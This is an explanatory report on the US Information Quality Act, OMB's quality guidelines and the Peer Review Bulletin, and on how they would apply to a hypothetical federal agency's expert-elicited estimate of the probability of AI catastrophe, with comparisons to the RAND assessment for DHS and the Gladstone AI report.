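# The US Information Quality Act and OMB peer review standards, and whether estimates of AI catastrophe could meet them

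## What the Information Quality Act requires and whom it binds

The Information Quality Act (IQA), sometimes called the Data Quality Act, is a two-paragraph United States law of December 2000 on the quality of what federal agencies publish. It directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues guidance to federal agencies, to set government-wide standards, and it lets affected people ask an agency to correct information that does not meet them. The standards cover census counts and air travel advisories, for which agencies have data and long practice. An estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe is much harder to assess against these standards because it rests mostly on expert judgment.

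Congress passed the Act as section 515 of a spending law for fiscal year 2001, Public Law 106-554. Copeland and Simpson (2004), in *The Information Quality Act*, a study for the Congressional Research Service, print the whole text. Subsection (a) gave OMB's director until September 30, 2001 to issue guidelines for "ensuring and maximizing the quality, objectivity, utility, and integrity" of the information that agencies disseminate. Under subsection (b), those guidelines had to require each agency to:

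- issue guidelines of its own within a year;
- set up a procedure through which "affected persons" can seek and obtain correction of information that does not comply;
- report periodically to OMB on the number and nature of complaints about accuracy, and on how it handled them.

Congress did not define "quality," "objectivity," "utility" or "integrity," set no penalty for violations, and did not mention peer review or risk assessment. Copeland and Simpson point out that what the Act requires therefore depends heavily on OMB's interpretation. OMB also added duties that are not in the Act. For example, an agency must offer an internal appeal to anyone whose correction request it refuses.

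### Origin and the dispute over its purpose

The idea for the Act came from Jim Tozzi, who reviewed regulations at OMB until he left in 1983 to consult for regulated companies. Federal Times' *Nixon's 'Nerd' Turns Regulations Watchdog* (2002) credits him with largely writing the Act as head of the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness, an industry-funded group. Chris Mooney's 2004 profile in Washington Monthly adds that Tozzi circulated the proposal during the 1990s as part of his work for Philip Morris, while tobacco companies were disputing the evidence on secondhand smoke. Tozzi maintains that the idea was his own and that other industries wanted it too.

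In 1998 a House committee report urged OMB to write information quality rules, but OMB did not. According to the Center for Effective Government's *Background on Data Quality Guidelines*, Tozzi's group and other industry representatives then persuaded Representative Jo Ann Emerson, a Missouri Republican on the Appropriations Committee, to put the demand into law. The Center, then named OMB Watch, opposed the Act throughout. Emerson's rider applied only to information that agencies themselves disseminate, whereas the 1998 language would also have covered information from outside bodies that receive federal money.

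Congress passed section 515 without hearings, debate or a committee report. Scientific American's *A Regulation on Regulations* quotes Rena Steinzor, a law professor at the University of Maryland, as saying that it passed "in the middle of the night". The Republican Policy Committee later disputed this account. According to the Center for Effective Government's *Republican Policy Committee Attempts to Bolster Data Quality Act*, the committee described the Act as another version of measures in the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995, on which Congress had held several hearings. The committee was partly right. *Information Quality Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, quotes a 1995 provision that told OMB to develop standards for disseminating information, which OMB had never done. But the earlier hearings were on that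 general duty, not on section 515, which added deadlines and a statutory procedure for correction.

Supporters see the Act as a check on poor government science, since a government report carries weight even when no regulation follows from it. In *Strengthening the Information Quality Act to Improve Federally Disseminated Public Health Information*, Bakst (2020) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that a scientific claim becomes very hard to overturn once an agency has endorsed it. He cites federal guidelines that began advising Americans to eat less fat in 1980 and dropped the advice only 35 years later, despite what he considers significant contrary evidence. He also makes a constitutional argument that, because Congress has given agencies wide discretion, the public should at least be able to challenge the facts on which they exercise it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce,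 the business federation, valued the chance to act early. Its vice president William Kovacs told Washington Monthly that work on a rule can begin ten years before anyone sees a draft, and that the Act lets companies intervene from the start.

Opponents, chiefly environmental and consumer groups, see that early entry point as the problem. Regulated companies can pay for critiques of individual studies, file them as complaints, and tie up agency staff for months before a rule exists. Critics call this strategy "paralysis by analysis". During the drafting, a scientific association similarly warned the Office of Management and Budget that interested parties could use the procedure to "impede, discredit, harass or stymie research". The comment appears in the first version of the office's guidelines, *Guidelines for Ensuring and Maximizing the Quality, Objectivity, Utility, and Integrity* (2001).

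Part of this dispute is about how often agencies publish bad science. John Graham, who ran OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) when it wrote the guidelines, said that whole books of case studies documented the failures. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner replied that the Act's promoters had offered virtually no evidence of a general problem. The early record fits neither side's forecast very well. Copeland and Simpson report that OMB counted only about 35 substantive correction requests in fiscal year 2003 and saw no effect on the pace of rulemaking. OMB Watch objected that OMB had undercounted and had not disclosed that nearly three-quarters of requests came from industry. The predicted flood of requests did not come in that first year, and neither did the "revolutionary impact on the regulatory process" that the Chamber expected. By 2020 Bakst, a supporter, was complaining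 that agencies had too much discretion for the Act to achieve its potential.

### The four quality terms

Agencies use the definitions in the Office of Management and Budget's *Guidelines for Ensuring and Maximizing the Quality, Objectivity, Utility, and Integrity* (2002), hereafter the 2002 guidelines.

*Quality* is the umbrella term, and the other three are its parts.

*Utility* means the usefulness of the information to its intended users, including the public, so an agency cannot judge usefulness only by its own needs. When readers need to know how the agency reached a figure in order to use it, transparency is part of utility.

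*Objectivity* covers both presentation and substance. The agency must present information accurately, clearly, completely and without bias, and in a proper context. It has to identify its sources as far as confidentiality allows and, for scientific or statistical material, the supporting data and models. Where appropriate, it should also disclose sources of error. In substance, the information must be accurate, reliable and unbiased, and the agency must have used sound statistical and research methods. Information must meet both requirements, so the results of a badly run survey are not objective even if the agency reports them candidly.

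*Integrity* refers only to the security of information, meaning its protection from unauthorized access or revision to prevent corruption or falsification. The researchers' honesty falls under objectivity.

OMB explained in the 2002 guidelines how strictly these terms apply: "The more important the information, the higher the quality standards." All information must meet a basic standard. Information with a clear and substantial impact on important public policies or private decisions, which OMB calls *influential*, must meet a higher one, including a test of whether an outsider could reproduce the analysis. OMB also accepted that quality costs money and staff time, and told agencies to weigh those costs against the benefits. An agency can therefore defend modest documentation for a minor web page but would struggle to defend it for a number that supports a major rule.

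### Which agencies the Act binds

The Act covers agencies subject to the Paperwork Reduction Act, which governs how the federal government collects and manages information. The definition, as Bakst quotes it, includes executive and military departments, government corporations, other executive branch establishments (including the Executive Office of the President), and independent regulatory agencies. The Act therefore covers the Commerce Department, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes guidance on AI risk. It also covers the Federal Communications Commission, which is not part of any cabinet department.

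The definition of an agency excludes the Government Accountability Office, the Federal Election Commission, the governments of the District of Columbia and the territories, and government-owned facilities that contractors operate, including laboratories engaged in national defense research and production. The last exclusion could matter for AI because it covers Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which a contractor runs, even though the Department of Energy, which owns the laboratory, is an agency. Companies, universities and think tanks are also not agencies, so they can publish estimates of the probability of catastrophe without meeting OMB's standards.

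### What legal weight each document has

Section 515 is a statute, so only Congress can change it. Every covered agency must keep its guidelines, correction procedure and complaint reports, whatever the current president thinks of them.

An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. Its legal authority comes from the Constitution or from powers that Congress has delegated, so it cannot override a statute. Agencies under the president's direction must follow it while it is in effect, and a later president can revoke it.

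OMB's own documents have less legal force, though the 2002 guidelines have more than the rest because Congress expressly ordered OMB to write them. Even so, they are not regulations. The National Research Council's *Ensuring the Quality of Data Disseminated by the Federal Government* (2003) describes guidelines as "non-binding norms", whereas an agency makes rules through public notice and comment, and rules ordinarily bind both the agency and the public. The original bill called for rules, but OMB insisted on guidelines.

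A bulletin is a more detailed OMB directive on one subject. To issue its December 2004 bulletin on the peer review of scientific information (the Peer Review Bulletin), OMB relied on the IQA, a 1993 executive order on regulatory review, and the president's constitutional authority to supervise the executive branch. OMB included a clause, quoted by ACUS, stating that the bulletin creates no right enforceable in court.

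OMB uses memoranda to instruct agency heads on how to carry out existing policy. Its 2019 memorandum required agencies to answer correction requests within 120 days. According to E&E News, it also required them to tailor their own definitions of influential information, and critics warned that the changes would give industry more chances to delay new rules.

The guidelines probably have more practical effect than "non-binding" suggests. ACUS records that courts have rejected every attempt to enforce the Act, but OIRA reviews significant draft rules before agencies can issue them. The Center for Effective Government noted in 2002 that Graham had already told agencies OIRA would look more favorably on proposals that followed certain risk assessment principles. An agency that disregards the guidelines may therefore still have to explain itself to OIRA, which wrote them.

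### The documents from 2000 to 2026

Most of these dates appear in the ACUS guide or in the Office of Management and Budget's *Information Policy*, its own index of guidance.

- **December 21, 2000:** Congress enacts section 515.
- **June 28, 2001:** OMB proposes guidelines and receives 100 comments.
- **September 28, 2001:** OMB publishes final guidelines but reopens the reproducibility standard for comment.
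- **February 22, 2002:** OMB republishes the completed guidelines, in force since January 3, at 67 Fed. Reg. 8452.
- **October 1, 2002:** Agencies' own guidelines fall due, and review before publication and correction procedures begin.
- **December 16, 2004:** OMB issues the Peer Review Bulletin, which the Federal Register prints on January 14, 2005 (70 Fed. Reg. 2664).
- **January 17, 2006:** OMB proposes a bulletin on risk assessment, which it later abandons.
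- **September 19, 2007:** OMB issues *Updated Principles for Risk Analysis* (memorandum M-07-24) instead.
- **January 14, 2019:** The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act, a statute on government data and evidence, becomes law.
- **April 24, 2019:** The Office of Management and Budget (2019) issues memorandum M-19-15 on improving how agencies implement the IQA.
- **December 21, 2023:** OIRA answers agencies' questions about that memorandum in the Office of Management and Budget's *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act* (2023).
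- **May 23, 2025:** President Trump signs Executive Order 14303, "Restoring Gold Standard Science".
- **February 24, 2026:** The House passes H.R. 6329, the U.S. Congress' *Information Quality Assurance Act of 2025* (2025).

H.R. 6329 is a bill and binds nobody yet. It went to the Senate on February 25, 2026, the last action Congress Docket listed as of June. If it became law, OMB would have a year to update the 2002 guidelines. When writing rules, agencies would then have to rely on the best reasonably available information that is fit for purpose. They would also have to place the critical factual material behind a rule in its public docket, with exceptions for legally protected material.

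### A hypothetical report on AI catastrophe

One hypothetical case will serve to test all these standards. Suppose a federal agency subject to the Paperwork Reduction Act wants to require companies to test AI models before release. To support the rule, it plans a report stating a probability of AI catastrophe by 2100, where catastrophe means very large loss of life or human extinction caused by AI. The agency takes its figure from the judgments of ten experts.

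This case is deliberately difficult. Nobody can check the figure against the outcome before the rule takes effect, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. The figure comes from only ten experts, so replacing two or three could change it. The planned rule also gives AI companies a reason to contest the figure, which they can do through the correction procedure.

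At a workshop that the National Research Council recorded while agencies were still drafting their guidelines, Mike MacCracken of the U.S. Global Change Research Program's office asked Graham how projections many years into the future could comply. Graham answered that agencies making projections or risk assessments would have to demonstrate their models and make them transparent enough for others to repeat the calculations. MacCracken's colleagues had climate models to show, but the hypothetical agency has only ten people's numbers, their reasons if it wrote them down, and the arithmetic it used to combine the numbers into one.

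## Deciding whether a risk estimate is covered

The hypothetical agency has to meet these standards only if it is a covered agency, its figure counts as "information," and it "disseminates" that figure. The first condition is met because the example concerns an agency subject to the Paperwork Reduction Act. The other two depend largely on how the agency words the figure and who releases it, so the agency has some choice about whether the standards apply.

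### What counts as information

The Office of Management and Budget's 2002 guidelines define information broadly, as any "representation of knowledge such as facts or data." The format doesn't matter, so charts, videos and web pages count, as do printed tables.

OMB's later guidance makes it hard for an agency to argue that a probability estimate for an event that has never happened cannot represent knowledge because nobody knows the probability. In its 2023 answers to agencies' questions, the Office of Management and Budget wrote that a representation of knowledge may include an assessment of data. It accepted that scientists may hold a range of defensible views on how to fill gaps in the evidence, but it did not exempt their assessments for that reason, and the test is still whether they are objective.

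OMB's *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005), the Peer Review Bulletin, defines scientific assessments to include work that "applies best professional judgment to bridge uncertainties in the available information," and lists health and safety risk assessments among the examples. So the Bulletin also suggests that the agency cannot avoid the standards just because its figure rests on judgment.

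### The exclusion for opinions

OMB's 2002 guidelines exclude opinions from the definition of information if the agency's presentation makes clear that it is offering "someone's opinion rather than fact or the agency's views." The exclusion therefore applies only if the agency shows readers whose opinion it is and the opinion is not the agency's own.

Suppose the agency asks ten experts for the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and publishes each answer with the expert's name. Each number is presented as a named person's opinion, so the exclusion applies. If the agency instead writes, "The agency estimates a 5 percent probability," it is giving its own view, and the exclusion does not apply, even if the 5 percent came from the same ten experts.

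The first version still contains some information, because the agency is asserting as fact that these ten people gave these answers to this question, and perhaps that they are leading experts in the field. The Office of Management and Budget includes factual errors and errors of attribution among those people can ask an agency to correct. An AI company could use the procedure to show that the agency had misquoted an expert or had asked some of the others a different question, but not to make an expert lower her number.

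A summary statistic is harder to classify. Suppose the ten answers are 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 15, 30 and 50 percent. The median is 5 percent and the mean is about 12 percent, and none of the experts gave either figure. If the agency writes, "The median answer was 5 percent," it could argue that it is only summarizing other people's opinions. But the agency did the calculation and chose the median over the mean, so it is safer to assume that the median counts as information. The agency would then have to defend only the arithmetic, the choice of statistic and the account of the survey. It would not have to show that the probability of catastrophe is 5 percent unless it presented the median as its own estimate.

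Agencies have also written the exclusion in different ways. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Final Guidelines for Ensuring the Quality of Disseminated Information* (2002) exclude "opinions or policy positions" that the office clearly presents as subjective, but do not repeat OMB's condition that the opinion must not be the agency's view. Read literally, this wording could let the office publish its own subjective probability of catastrophe outside the standards. That reading would conflict with OMB's definition, though, and a probability is a claim about what will happen, not a policy position.

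The closest precedent for an agency whose main product is expert judgment comes from nuclear waste. Congress created the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board to evaluate the Energy Department's scientific work on disposal, including at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Nearly everything the Board publishes is its members' opinion of material that others have given it. In its own guidelines, the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board (2002) acknowledged that its opinions "have a subjective element," as all expert judgments do. It did not treat them as exempt. It concluded that it should make every effort to meet OMB's standards of objectivity, reproducibility and transparency, and it committed itself to:

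- revealing any technical analyses from which an opinion directly derives;
- making clear the logic and rationale for the opinion;
- making every effort to ensure that the underlying information is credible.

The Board excludes reports that carry a disclaimer, and the opinions of individual members and staff when it makes clear that they are not the Board's view. The standards can therefore apply to an expert's judgment once the Board adopts it, even if they did not apply when the Board published it under her name. Other agencies do not have to copy this approach, but OMB had a chance to object to it because every agency had to submit its draft guidelines to OMB for review.

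### When a rule relies on the figure

The hypothetical agency might try publishing the ten answers as opinions, which fall outside the standards, and then citing them a year later to support its rule on testing AI models.

OMB's 2002 guidelines include a hypothetical with a similar sequence of events. Two agencies release five peer-reviewed studies without expecting any of them to have a clear and substantial impact on policy. In 2005 one of the agencies proposes a far-reaching regulation based on the results. By relying on the studies in its notice of proposed rulemaking, the agency disseminates them again, this time as influential information. It must check them against the stricter standards before it publishes the notice.

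In *Agency Draft Information Quality Guidelines*, a memorandum reviewing the agencies' first drafts, Graham (2002) pressed them to adopt this principle. He cited the Environmental Protection Agency's draft, which applies the standards whenever the agency "adopts, endorses or uses" information to support a regulation, guidance or other decision. The Transportation Department's draft extended the principle to technical material that the public submits in comments on a proposed rule. Graham told other agencies, particularly those likely to use influential information, to include similar provisions. If an advocacy group sent the hypothetical agency its own estimate of catastrophe, wording like this would require the agency to vouch for the number only once the agency relied on it.

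These examples all concern studies and technical submissions. OMB does not say what happens when an agency relies on material that it first published as opinion. The better reading is probably that the figure is then covered, because an agency that justifies a rule with a 5 percent risk is treating 5 percent as a fact about the world or as its own view. The agency could instead write that four of the ten experts put the risk at 10 percent or more and that this level of concern justifies testing. It would then have to defend the survey rather than the probability, but its case for the rule would be weaker, since critics could ask why these ten people's concern should count.

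### Initiated and sponsored distribution

Dissemination means distribution to the public that an agency initiates or sponsors. An agency initiates distribution when it publishes its own work. OMB's 2002 guidelines give the example of a risk assessment that an agency prepares to inform possible regulation, which describes the hypothetical report almost exactly.

The standards also apply when an agency distributes an outside document in a way that "reasonably suggests that the agency agrees with the information." A bare hyperlink to a university's survey of AI researchers does not count as dissemination, but copying the survey's headline figure onto the agency's page, under a heading such as "How large is the risk?", probably would.

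Sponsorship matters most for contractors. Under the 2002 guidelines, an agency sponsors distribution if it directs an outside party to release information or has the authority to review and approve the information before release. Neither paying for the research nor owning the rights to it is enough. Suppose the hypothetical agency hires a research firm to interview the ten experts. The agency has sponsored the publication if the contract gives it the right to approve the text, but not if the firm decides whether to publish and what to write. Similarly, an agency has not initiated the distribution when its own scientists publish in the same way as academic colleagues.

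OMB advises researchers in both situations to add a disclaimer that the views are their own and do not necessarily reflect the agency's, to avoid confusion about who is speaking. A disclaimer does not change who had the authority to approve the text, so it should not by itself take a sponsored report outside the 2002 guidelines.

A disclaimer matters more under the Peer Review Bulletin, which also requires that a document represent an official view of one or more agencies. A contractor's report with an accurate disclaimer could therefore be subject to the general quality standards and the correction procedure but not to the Bulletin's peer review requirements. If the agency later planned to base a factual determination on the report, and the information was influential, the Bulletin would apply too.

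The Bulletin also lets an agency release a draft solely for peer review without the release counting as dissemination, provided the draft carries a prescribed statement that it does not represent any agency determination or policy. If the draft is highly relevant to a specific regulatory question, as a draft of the hypothetical report would be, the statement must appear on every page.

### Excluded channels

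Some releases of information by an agency do not count as dissemination. OMB excludes sharing within and between agencies, distribution limited to government employees, contractors or grantees, and responses to Freedom of Information Act requests. If a journalist obtained an internal memo with the 5 percent figure through such a request, the memo would not become subject to the standards. OMB also excludes correspondence with individuals, archival records, public filings, subpoenas, press releases and adjudications.

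The press release exclusion could have become a large loophole, since an agency could have announced a probability of catastrophe in a press release and never published a report. Graham urged agencies to limit the exclusion to information they had already disseminated in another way, as the Environmental Protection Agency's draft already did. OMB (2002) adopted a similar limit in the guidelines for its own publications, and required the earlier release to have complied with the standards. OSTP limited its exemption to facts already disseminated. OMB's government-wide definition still has no such limit, so an agency would need to check its own guidelines before announcing the estimate this way.

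Testimony to Congress raises the same problem. The Justice and Transportation Departments' drafts excluded testimony that they did not simultaneously release to the public. Graham wanted agencies to exclude it only if they had already disseminated the information.

The exclusion for adjudications covers findings that an agency makes in proceedings involving specific parties. If the testing rule were in force, for example, the agency might forbid a company to release a model because it found the risk of catastrophe too high. The company could contest that finding in the proceeding, and OMB saw no need to provide a second way to do so. But repeating the finding later in a general report on AI risk would count as dissemination.

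An agency could also ask an outside advisory committee for the estimate. OSTP excludes advisory committee reports from its quality guidelines because the committees exercise independent judgment and the law requires the office to make their reports public. It reviews their information for quality only if it plans to rely on it in another publication. An agency with similar guidelines could appoint the ten experts to a committee and post their report without vouching for the estimate, but the standards would apply once the agency based a rule on the report.

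### How three real documents fall

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) is the federal document closest to the hypothetical report. It covers AI, nuclear war, pandemics and three other hazards. It originated in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which makes the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) responsible for an assessment of existential and global catastrophic risks over the next 30 years. According to the definitions quoted in The Honest Broker's *Global Existential Risks* (2024), an existential risk is the potential for an outcome "that would result in human extinction," and a global catastrophic risk is the risk of events serious enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization.

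FEMA and the department's science directorate gave the work to a research center that RAND, a nonprofit research organization, runs for the department under contract. RAND is not an agency, so coverage depends on the department's role in the release. The evidence on that role is mixed. Willis and colleagues include a notice that their results "do not necessarily reflect official DHS opinion or policy." This looks like standard wording, since RAND's *Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center 2022–2023 Annual Report* (2024) carries nearly the same notice, so it is little evidence of what the department thought of this assessment. The document is also marked "Approved for public release," without naming who approved it. Commentators disagreed about the publisher. RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), a newsletter of October 31, called it "a new RAND report," while The Honest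 Broker wrote two weeks later that the department had published it.

The department probably sponsored the release, because it commissioned the work to meet its own statutory duty and the approval line suggests that someone had to clear the text. The contract would show whether RAND alone controlled publication, in which case the department only funded the research. The Peer Review Bulletin probably does not apply in either case, because of the disclaimer. For AI, the dispute matters little in practice, since Willis and colleagues call the likelihood of catastrophe "deeply uncertain" in their summary and give no figure that anyone could ask the department to correct.

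The same test applies to the 2024 report on AI risks that the State Department commissioned from Gladstone AI, a private company. Commissioning the report does not by itself make State responsible for its contents under the Act. State sponsored the report if it directed Gladstone to publish it or had the right to approve the text. If Gladstone decided on its own what to release, the standards do not cover the report until an agency adopts or relies on it.

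Model evaluations that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation publishes as its own are much easier to classify. Commerce is a covered agency, test results are data, and the Center initiates the distribution when it posts them. Results that it shares only with other agencies are not disseminated. If the hypothetical agency used a published failure rate on a set of tests to support its 5 percent probability of catastrophe, the step from that rate to the probability would be a further claim that the agency itself would have to substantiate.

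## Deciding whether the estimate is influential or highly influential

Once the agency accepts that the standards cover its figure, it has to decide whether the figure is important enough for either of OMB's two tiers above the basic standard. *Influential scientific information* must meet the reproducibility standard and go through peer review before publication. A *highly influential scientific assessment* is a kind of influential information that needs a more demanding review, mostly by people outside the agency.

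The agency decides whether information is influential, but either the agency or the OIRA administrator can decide that an assessment is highly influential. This arrangement followed a dispute over OMB's role. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Peer Review*, some observers feared that OMB's first proposal would create a centralized review system inside OMB, open to political manipulation or control by regulated companies. OMB's revised proposal of April 2004 left agencies substantial discretion to decide what is influential.

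### The "clear and substantial impact" test

Under the Office of Management and Budget's 2002 guidelines, information is influential only if the agency "can reasonably determine" that publishing it will have or does have a "clear and substantial" impact. OMB's interim definition of September 2001 was broader. Commenters objected that it required "much speculation on the part of agencies," and OMB agreed. It added "clear and substantial" so that agencies would not have to guess at remote effects. It also added "or does have" because an agency sometimes publishes information at the same time as the policy change it supports. The hypothetical agency would do this if it released its report together with the proposed testing rule.

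A report can also be influential without any rule. In the Peer Review Bulletin, OMB notes that the government's description of a technology can affect whether the technology is economically viable, and that a federal risk assessment can influence what state agencies and international bodies do. Suppose the agency dropped its testing rule but still published the 5 percent figure. Suppose also that several large insurers had already told the agency they would stop covering AI developers if a federal estimate exceeded 1 percent. The agency could then reasonably determine that publication would have a clear and substantial impact on private decisions. A general expectation that investors might take notice would not be enough.

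### When the figure is a principal basis for a decision

In a 2019 memorandum, the Office of Management and Budget clarified how much a decision must depend on a piece of information for that information to be influential, which the 2002 definition had left open. Information used in a policy decision is influential when it is "a principal basis" for the decision. This means that, without the information, officials would find it difficult to reach the same decision, or the decision would lose its fundamental scientific, financial or statistical underpinnings. Information is not influential merely because the decision is important, since a major rule can also include minor evidence.

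The agency can apply this test by deleting the figure from its draft and checking whether the argument still holds. If the draft argues that companies should pay for testing because there is a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100, and offers little other evidence, the argument fails without the figure, so the figure is influential.

Now suppose the agency has test results showing that several released models help users sabotage water systems, along with records of people who tried it. The draft relies on that evidence and mentions the 5 percent figure once, in a paragraph on what experts think. The agency would propose the same rule without that paragraph, so the figure is not influential for this rule, and the agency can publish it under the basic standard.

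The agency would have to be careful in claiming this second position. OMB wrote "a principal basis," so a rule can have several, and strong test results would not disqualify the estimate. OMB's test also applies to a "piece or body of information," so the agency could not argue that no single expert's answer made a difference when the ten answers together did. The figure might also matter most in the economic analysis. If the agency multiplies the harm from a catastrophe by 5 percent to show that the rule's benefits exceed its costs, deleting the figure removes those benefits, even if the rest of the draft says little about it.

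The 2019 test also covers only policy decisions. In its 2023 answers to agencies, the Office of Management and Budget wrote that the memorandum builds on the 2002 guidelines and does not replace them. The figure in the second draft could therefore still be influential because of its effect on insurers. If an agency doesn't need the figure, leaving it out may be simplest.

### How agencies have defined "influential"

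OMB lets each agency define "influential" in a way that suits its work. In 2019 it complained that many agencies had copied OMB's wording. It told them to list the types of influential information they produce and to set up a rigorous process for classifying everything else.

The Commerce Department has a more specific definition in at least one of its branches. NOAA Fisheries' *OMB Peer Review Bulletin Guidance* (2012), written for staff of the federal marine fisheries service, takes from the guidelines of its parent agency the rule that a clear and substantial impact is one with "a high probability of occurring." If the impact is "merely arguable or a judgment call," the information is probably not influential. The guidance adds two considerations, citing the Agriculture Department's definition for the first:

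- how many parties the information affects, so that information about an entire industry is more likely to be influential than information about one company;
- how costly or serious the effect is for them.

Staff have to balance these considerations case by case and consult the agency's lawyers if they are unsure. The hypothetical rule would affect only ten developers, but if those ten make up most of the industry and each faces a large bill, both considerations support classifying the estimate as "influential."

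NOAA Fisheries treats disagreement about whether an impact is highly probable as a sign that the information is not influential. Under this approach, a stand-alone report on AI catastrophe could easily count as neither influential nor highly influential, since officials might well disagree about whether anyone would act on it. An agency following OMB's wording could still reasonably determine that the impact was clear despite the disagreement. The difference disappears once the agency proposes a rule based on the report's estimate, because the impact on policy is then no longer a guess.

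On its page of information quality standards, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) describes the subject as including influential scientific, financial and statistical information, but not operational information. That distinction helps classify a notice about airport security lines, which is operational, but helps little in deciding whether a probability of catastrophe, which is plainly not operational, is influential.

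An agency would have difficulty arguing that a forecast of AI catastrophe is not "scientific" information, because OMB's definition includes analyses based on engineering and on the behavioral and social sciences. NOAA Fisheries thought this definition covered nearly all information, presumably by accident, and reports that NOAA narrowed it to a list of fields. That list still includes engineering and the behavioral sciences, so a probability elicited from AI researchers would probably qualify under either definition.

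### Highly influential scientific assessments

An influential document can count as highly influential only if it is also a *scientific assessment*. A report that weighs ten answers and concludes that the probability is 5 percent is an assessment, while a table that only lists the answers is closer to data.

The assessment is highly influential if it meets either the economic test or the narrative test, as NOAA Fisheries calls them. It meets the economic test if it could have an impact of more than $500 million in any one year, and the narrative test if it is novel, controversial or precedent-setting, or has significant interagency interest.

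Under the economic test, OMB counts the costs or benefits of a regulation based on the information, whether they fall on the public or the private sector. If the hypothetical rule applied to ten developers and each spent $60 million a year on testing, the total would be $600 million, which exceeds the threshold. With eight developers, the total would be $480 million, which is below it. The total has to exceed the threshold in only one year, so the assessment would also qualify if each of the ten developers spent $60 million in the first year to build testing facilities and $20 million a year afterward.

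The economic test is also worded more loosely than the test for the lower tier. Information is influential only if the agency can reasonably determine that its impact *will* occur, whereas the economic test requires only that the assessment *could* have a *potential* impact of that size. The agency therefore does not have to predict that all ten developers will stay in the market. The Bulletin also does not adjust the $500 million for inflation, so the test has become easier to meet since 2004.

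Counting benefits makes the test even easier to meet, and somewhat circular, because the estimate then helps determine how strictly the agency has to review it. Suppose testing cost almost nothing, but the agency claimed that it would cut the probability of a catastrophe from 5 percent to 4.9 percent. If the catastrophe would kill 10 million people and the agency values each life at $10 million, the loss is $100 trillion, and a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point is worth $100 billion. Spread evenly over 75 years, without discounting, that is about $1.3 billion a year. If the experts had instead put the probability at 0.01 percent, eliminating the risk entirely would be worth only about $130 million a year on the same assumptions.

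The agency doesn't need this arithmetic if the narrative test applies. OMB suggests that the test may be most useful when an agency has trouble predicting the economic effect. It also explains that either the method or the interpretation can be novel or precedent-setting.

The hypothetical report would very probably qualify as highly influential even if each developer spent only $6 million a year, or $60 million in total, because it would need to be only one of the following: novel, controversial, precedent-setting or of significant interest to other agencies. RAND declined to give a probability for AI in its assessment for Homeland Security, so a federal figure would be novel at least by comparison with the closest federal document. The figure would be controversial, since the ten experts' answers range from 0.1 to 50 percent, a factor of 500. If other agencies later copied the method for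 other hazards, the report would have set a precedent. The departments responsible for defense, energy, commerce and homeland security would all have reason to be interested in it.

An agency that wanted to avoid the stricter review could try to describe its work as a routine use of expert elicitation, a structured way of obtaining probabilities from experts that federal agencies have used for other risks. That might rebut the claim that the work is novel, but the result would still be controversial.

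If the agency classified its report as influential, the OIRA administrator could still designate it highly influential. But the Bulletin defines influential scientific information only by what the agency can determine, so on a strict reading the administrator could not designate a report that the agency had reasonably judged not to be influential. That limit would matter little in practice for the hypothetical report, because OIRA would also review the testing rule and could press the agency to reconsider before letting the rule proceed.

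OMB requires agencies to publish their peer review plans, including whether they expect each document to be influential or highly influential, and to consider public comments on the plans. An AI company that wanted closer scrutiny of the 5 percent figure could ask for the "highly influential" designation before the review began.

### Exemptions from peer review

The Bulletin exempts some information from peer review even when it is influential. The IQA still applies to exempt information, so the agency has to meet the other quality standards and answer requests for correction. The exemption also does not carry over if the agency later uses the information in a rulemaking that is not exempt.

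#### National security and foreign affairs

Agencies may skip peer review of information related to certain national security or foreign affairs matters, or to trade or treaty negotiations, but only if review would interfere with the need for secrecy or promptness. An agency that plans to publish a probability of catastrophe to justify a rule cannot easily claim that the probability must stay secret. It would have a better argument for keeping some of the supporting material secret, such as an expert's account of how a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

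#### Time-sensitive health and safety information

The exemption for health or safety information applies when the agency determines that the release is time-sensitive. OMB's example is a finding based mainly on a recent clinical trial whose design had already passed peer review. An estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 seems a poor fit for this exemption, particularly if the agency will spend a year or more writing a rule.

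The agency would have a stronger case if its experts placed most of the risk in the next two years. It could then follow the clinical trial example and have reviewers approve the questions and the method of combining answers before any interviews. Publishing the results quickly would be easier to defend if reviewers had already seen everything except the answers.

#### Regulatory impact analyses

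A regulatory impact analysis is an agency's estimate of the costs and benefits of a proposed rule. It is exempt if it goes through interagency review under the 1993 executive order on regulatory review, because OMB thought this review already provided a check. But the underlying data and analytical models are not exempt.

The hypothetical agency would probably put its 5 percent figure into an impact analysis, which as a whole would not need peer review. But the ten experts' answers are original data, and the formula that combines them and converts the result into dollars is an analytical model, so both would still be subject to the peer review requirements. Moving the estimate from a separate report into the impact analysis would therefore spare the agency very little peer review.

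It is less clear whether peer review applies if the agency assumes a probability of 5 percent "for illustration," without surveying anyone. If the rule's benefits exceed its costs only under that assumption, the assumption is part of the model and reviewers should see it, although the agency could say that an assumption is not data.

In its 2019 memorandum, OMB also expects agencies to obtain peer review of complex models behind economically significant rules before sending the draft rules to OIRA. An agency can skip a new review if another agency has already had the same method reviewed and that review addressed the issues that matter for the new use. OMB wants the agency to record that judgment in the document it publishes. A review of expert elicitation for earthquake damage, for example, probably would not be enough for an estimate of AI catastrophe, because reviewers can compare experts'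 answers about earthquakes with a historical record.

#### Other exemptions and waivers

The Bulletin also exempts actuarial information, but this probably doesn't cover a probability of AI catastrophe, even though insurers use probabilities too. Actuaries normally work from records of past losses, and no such record exists for AI catastrophes. OMB also groups actuarial information with accounting, budget and financial information, which suggests it meant ordinary financial calculations.

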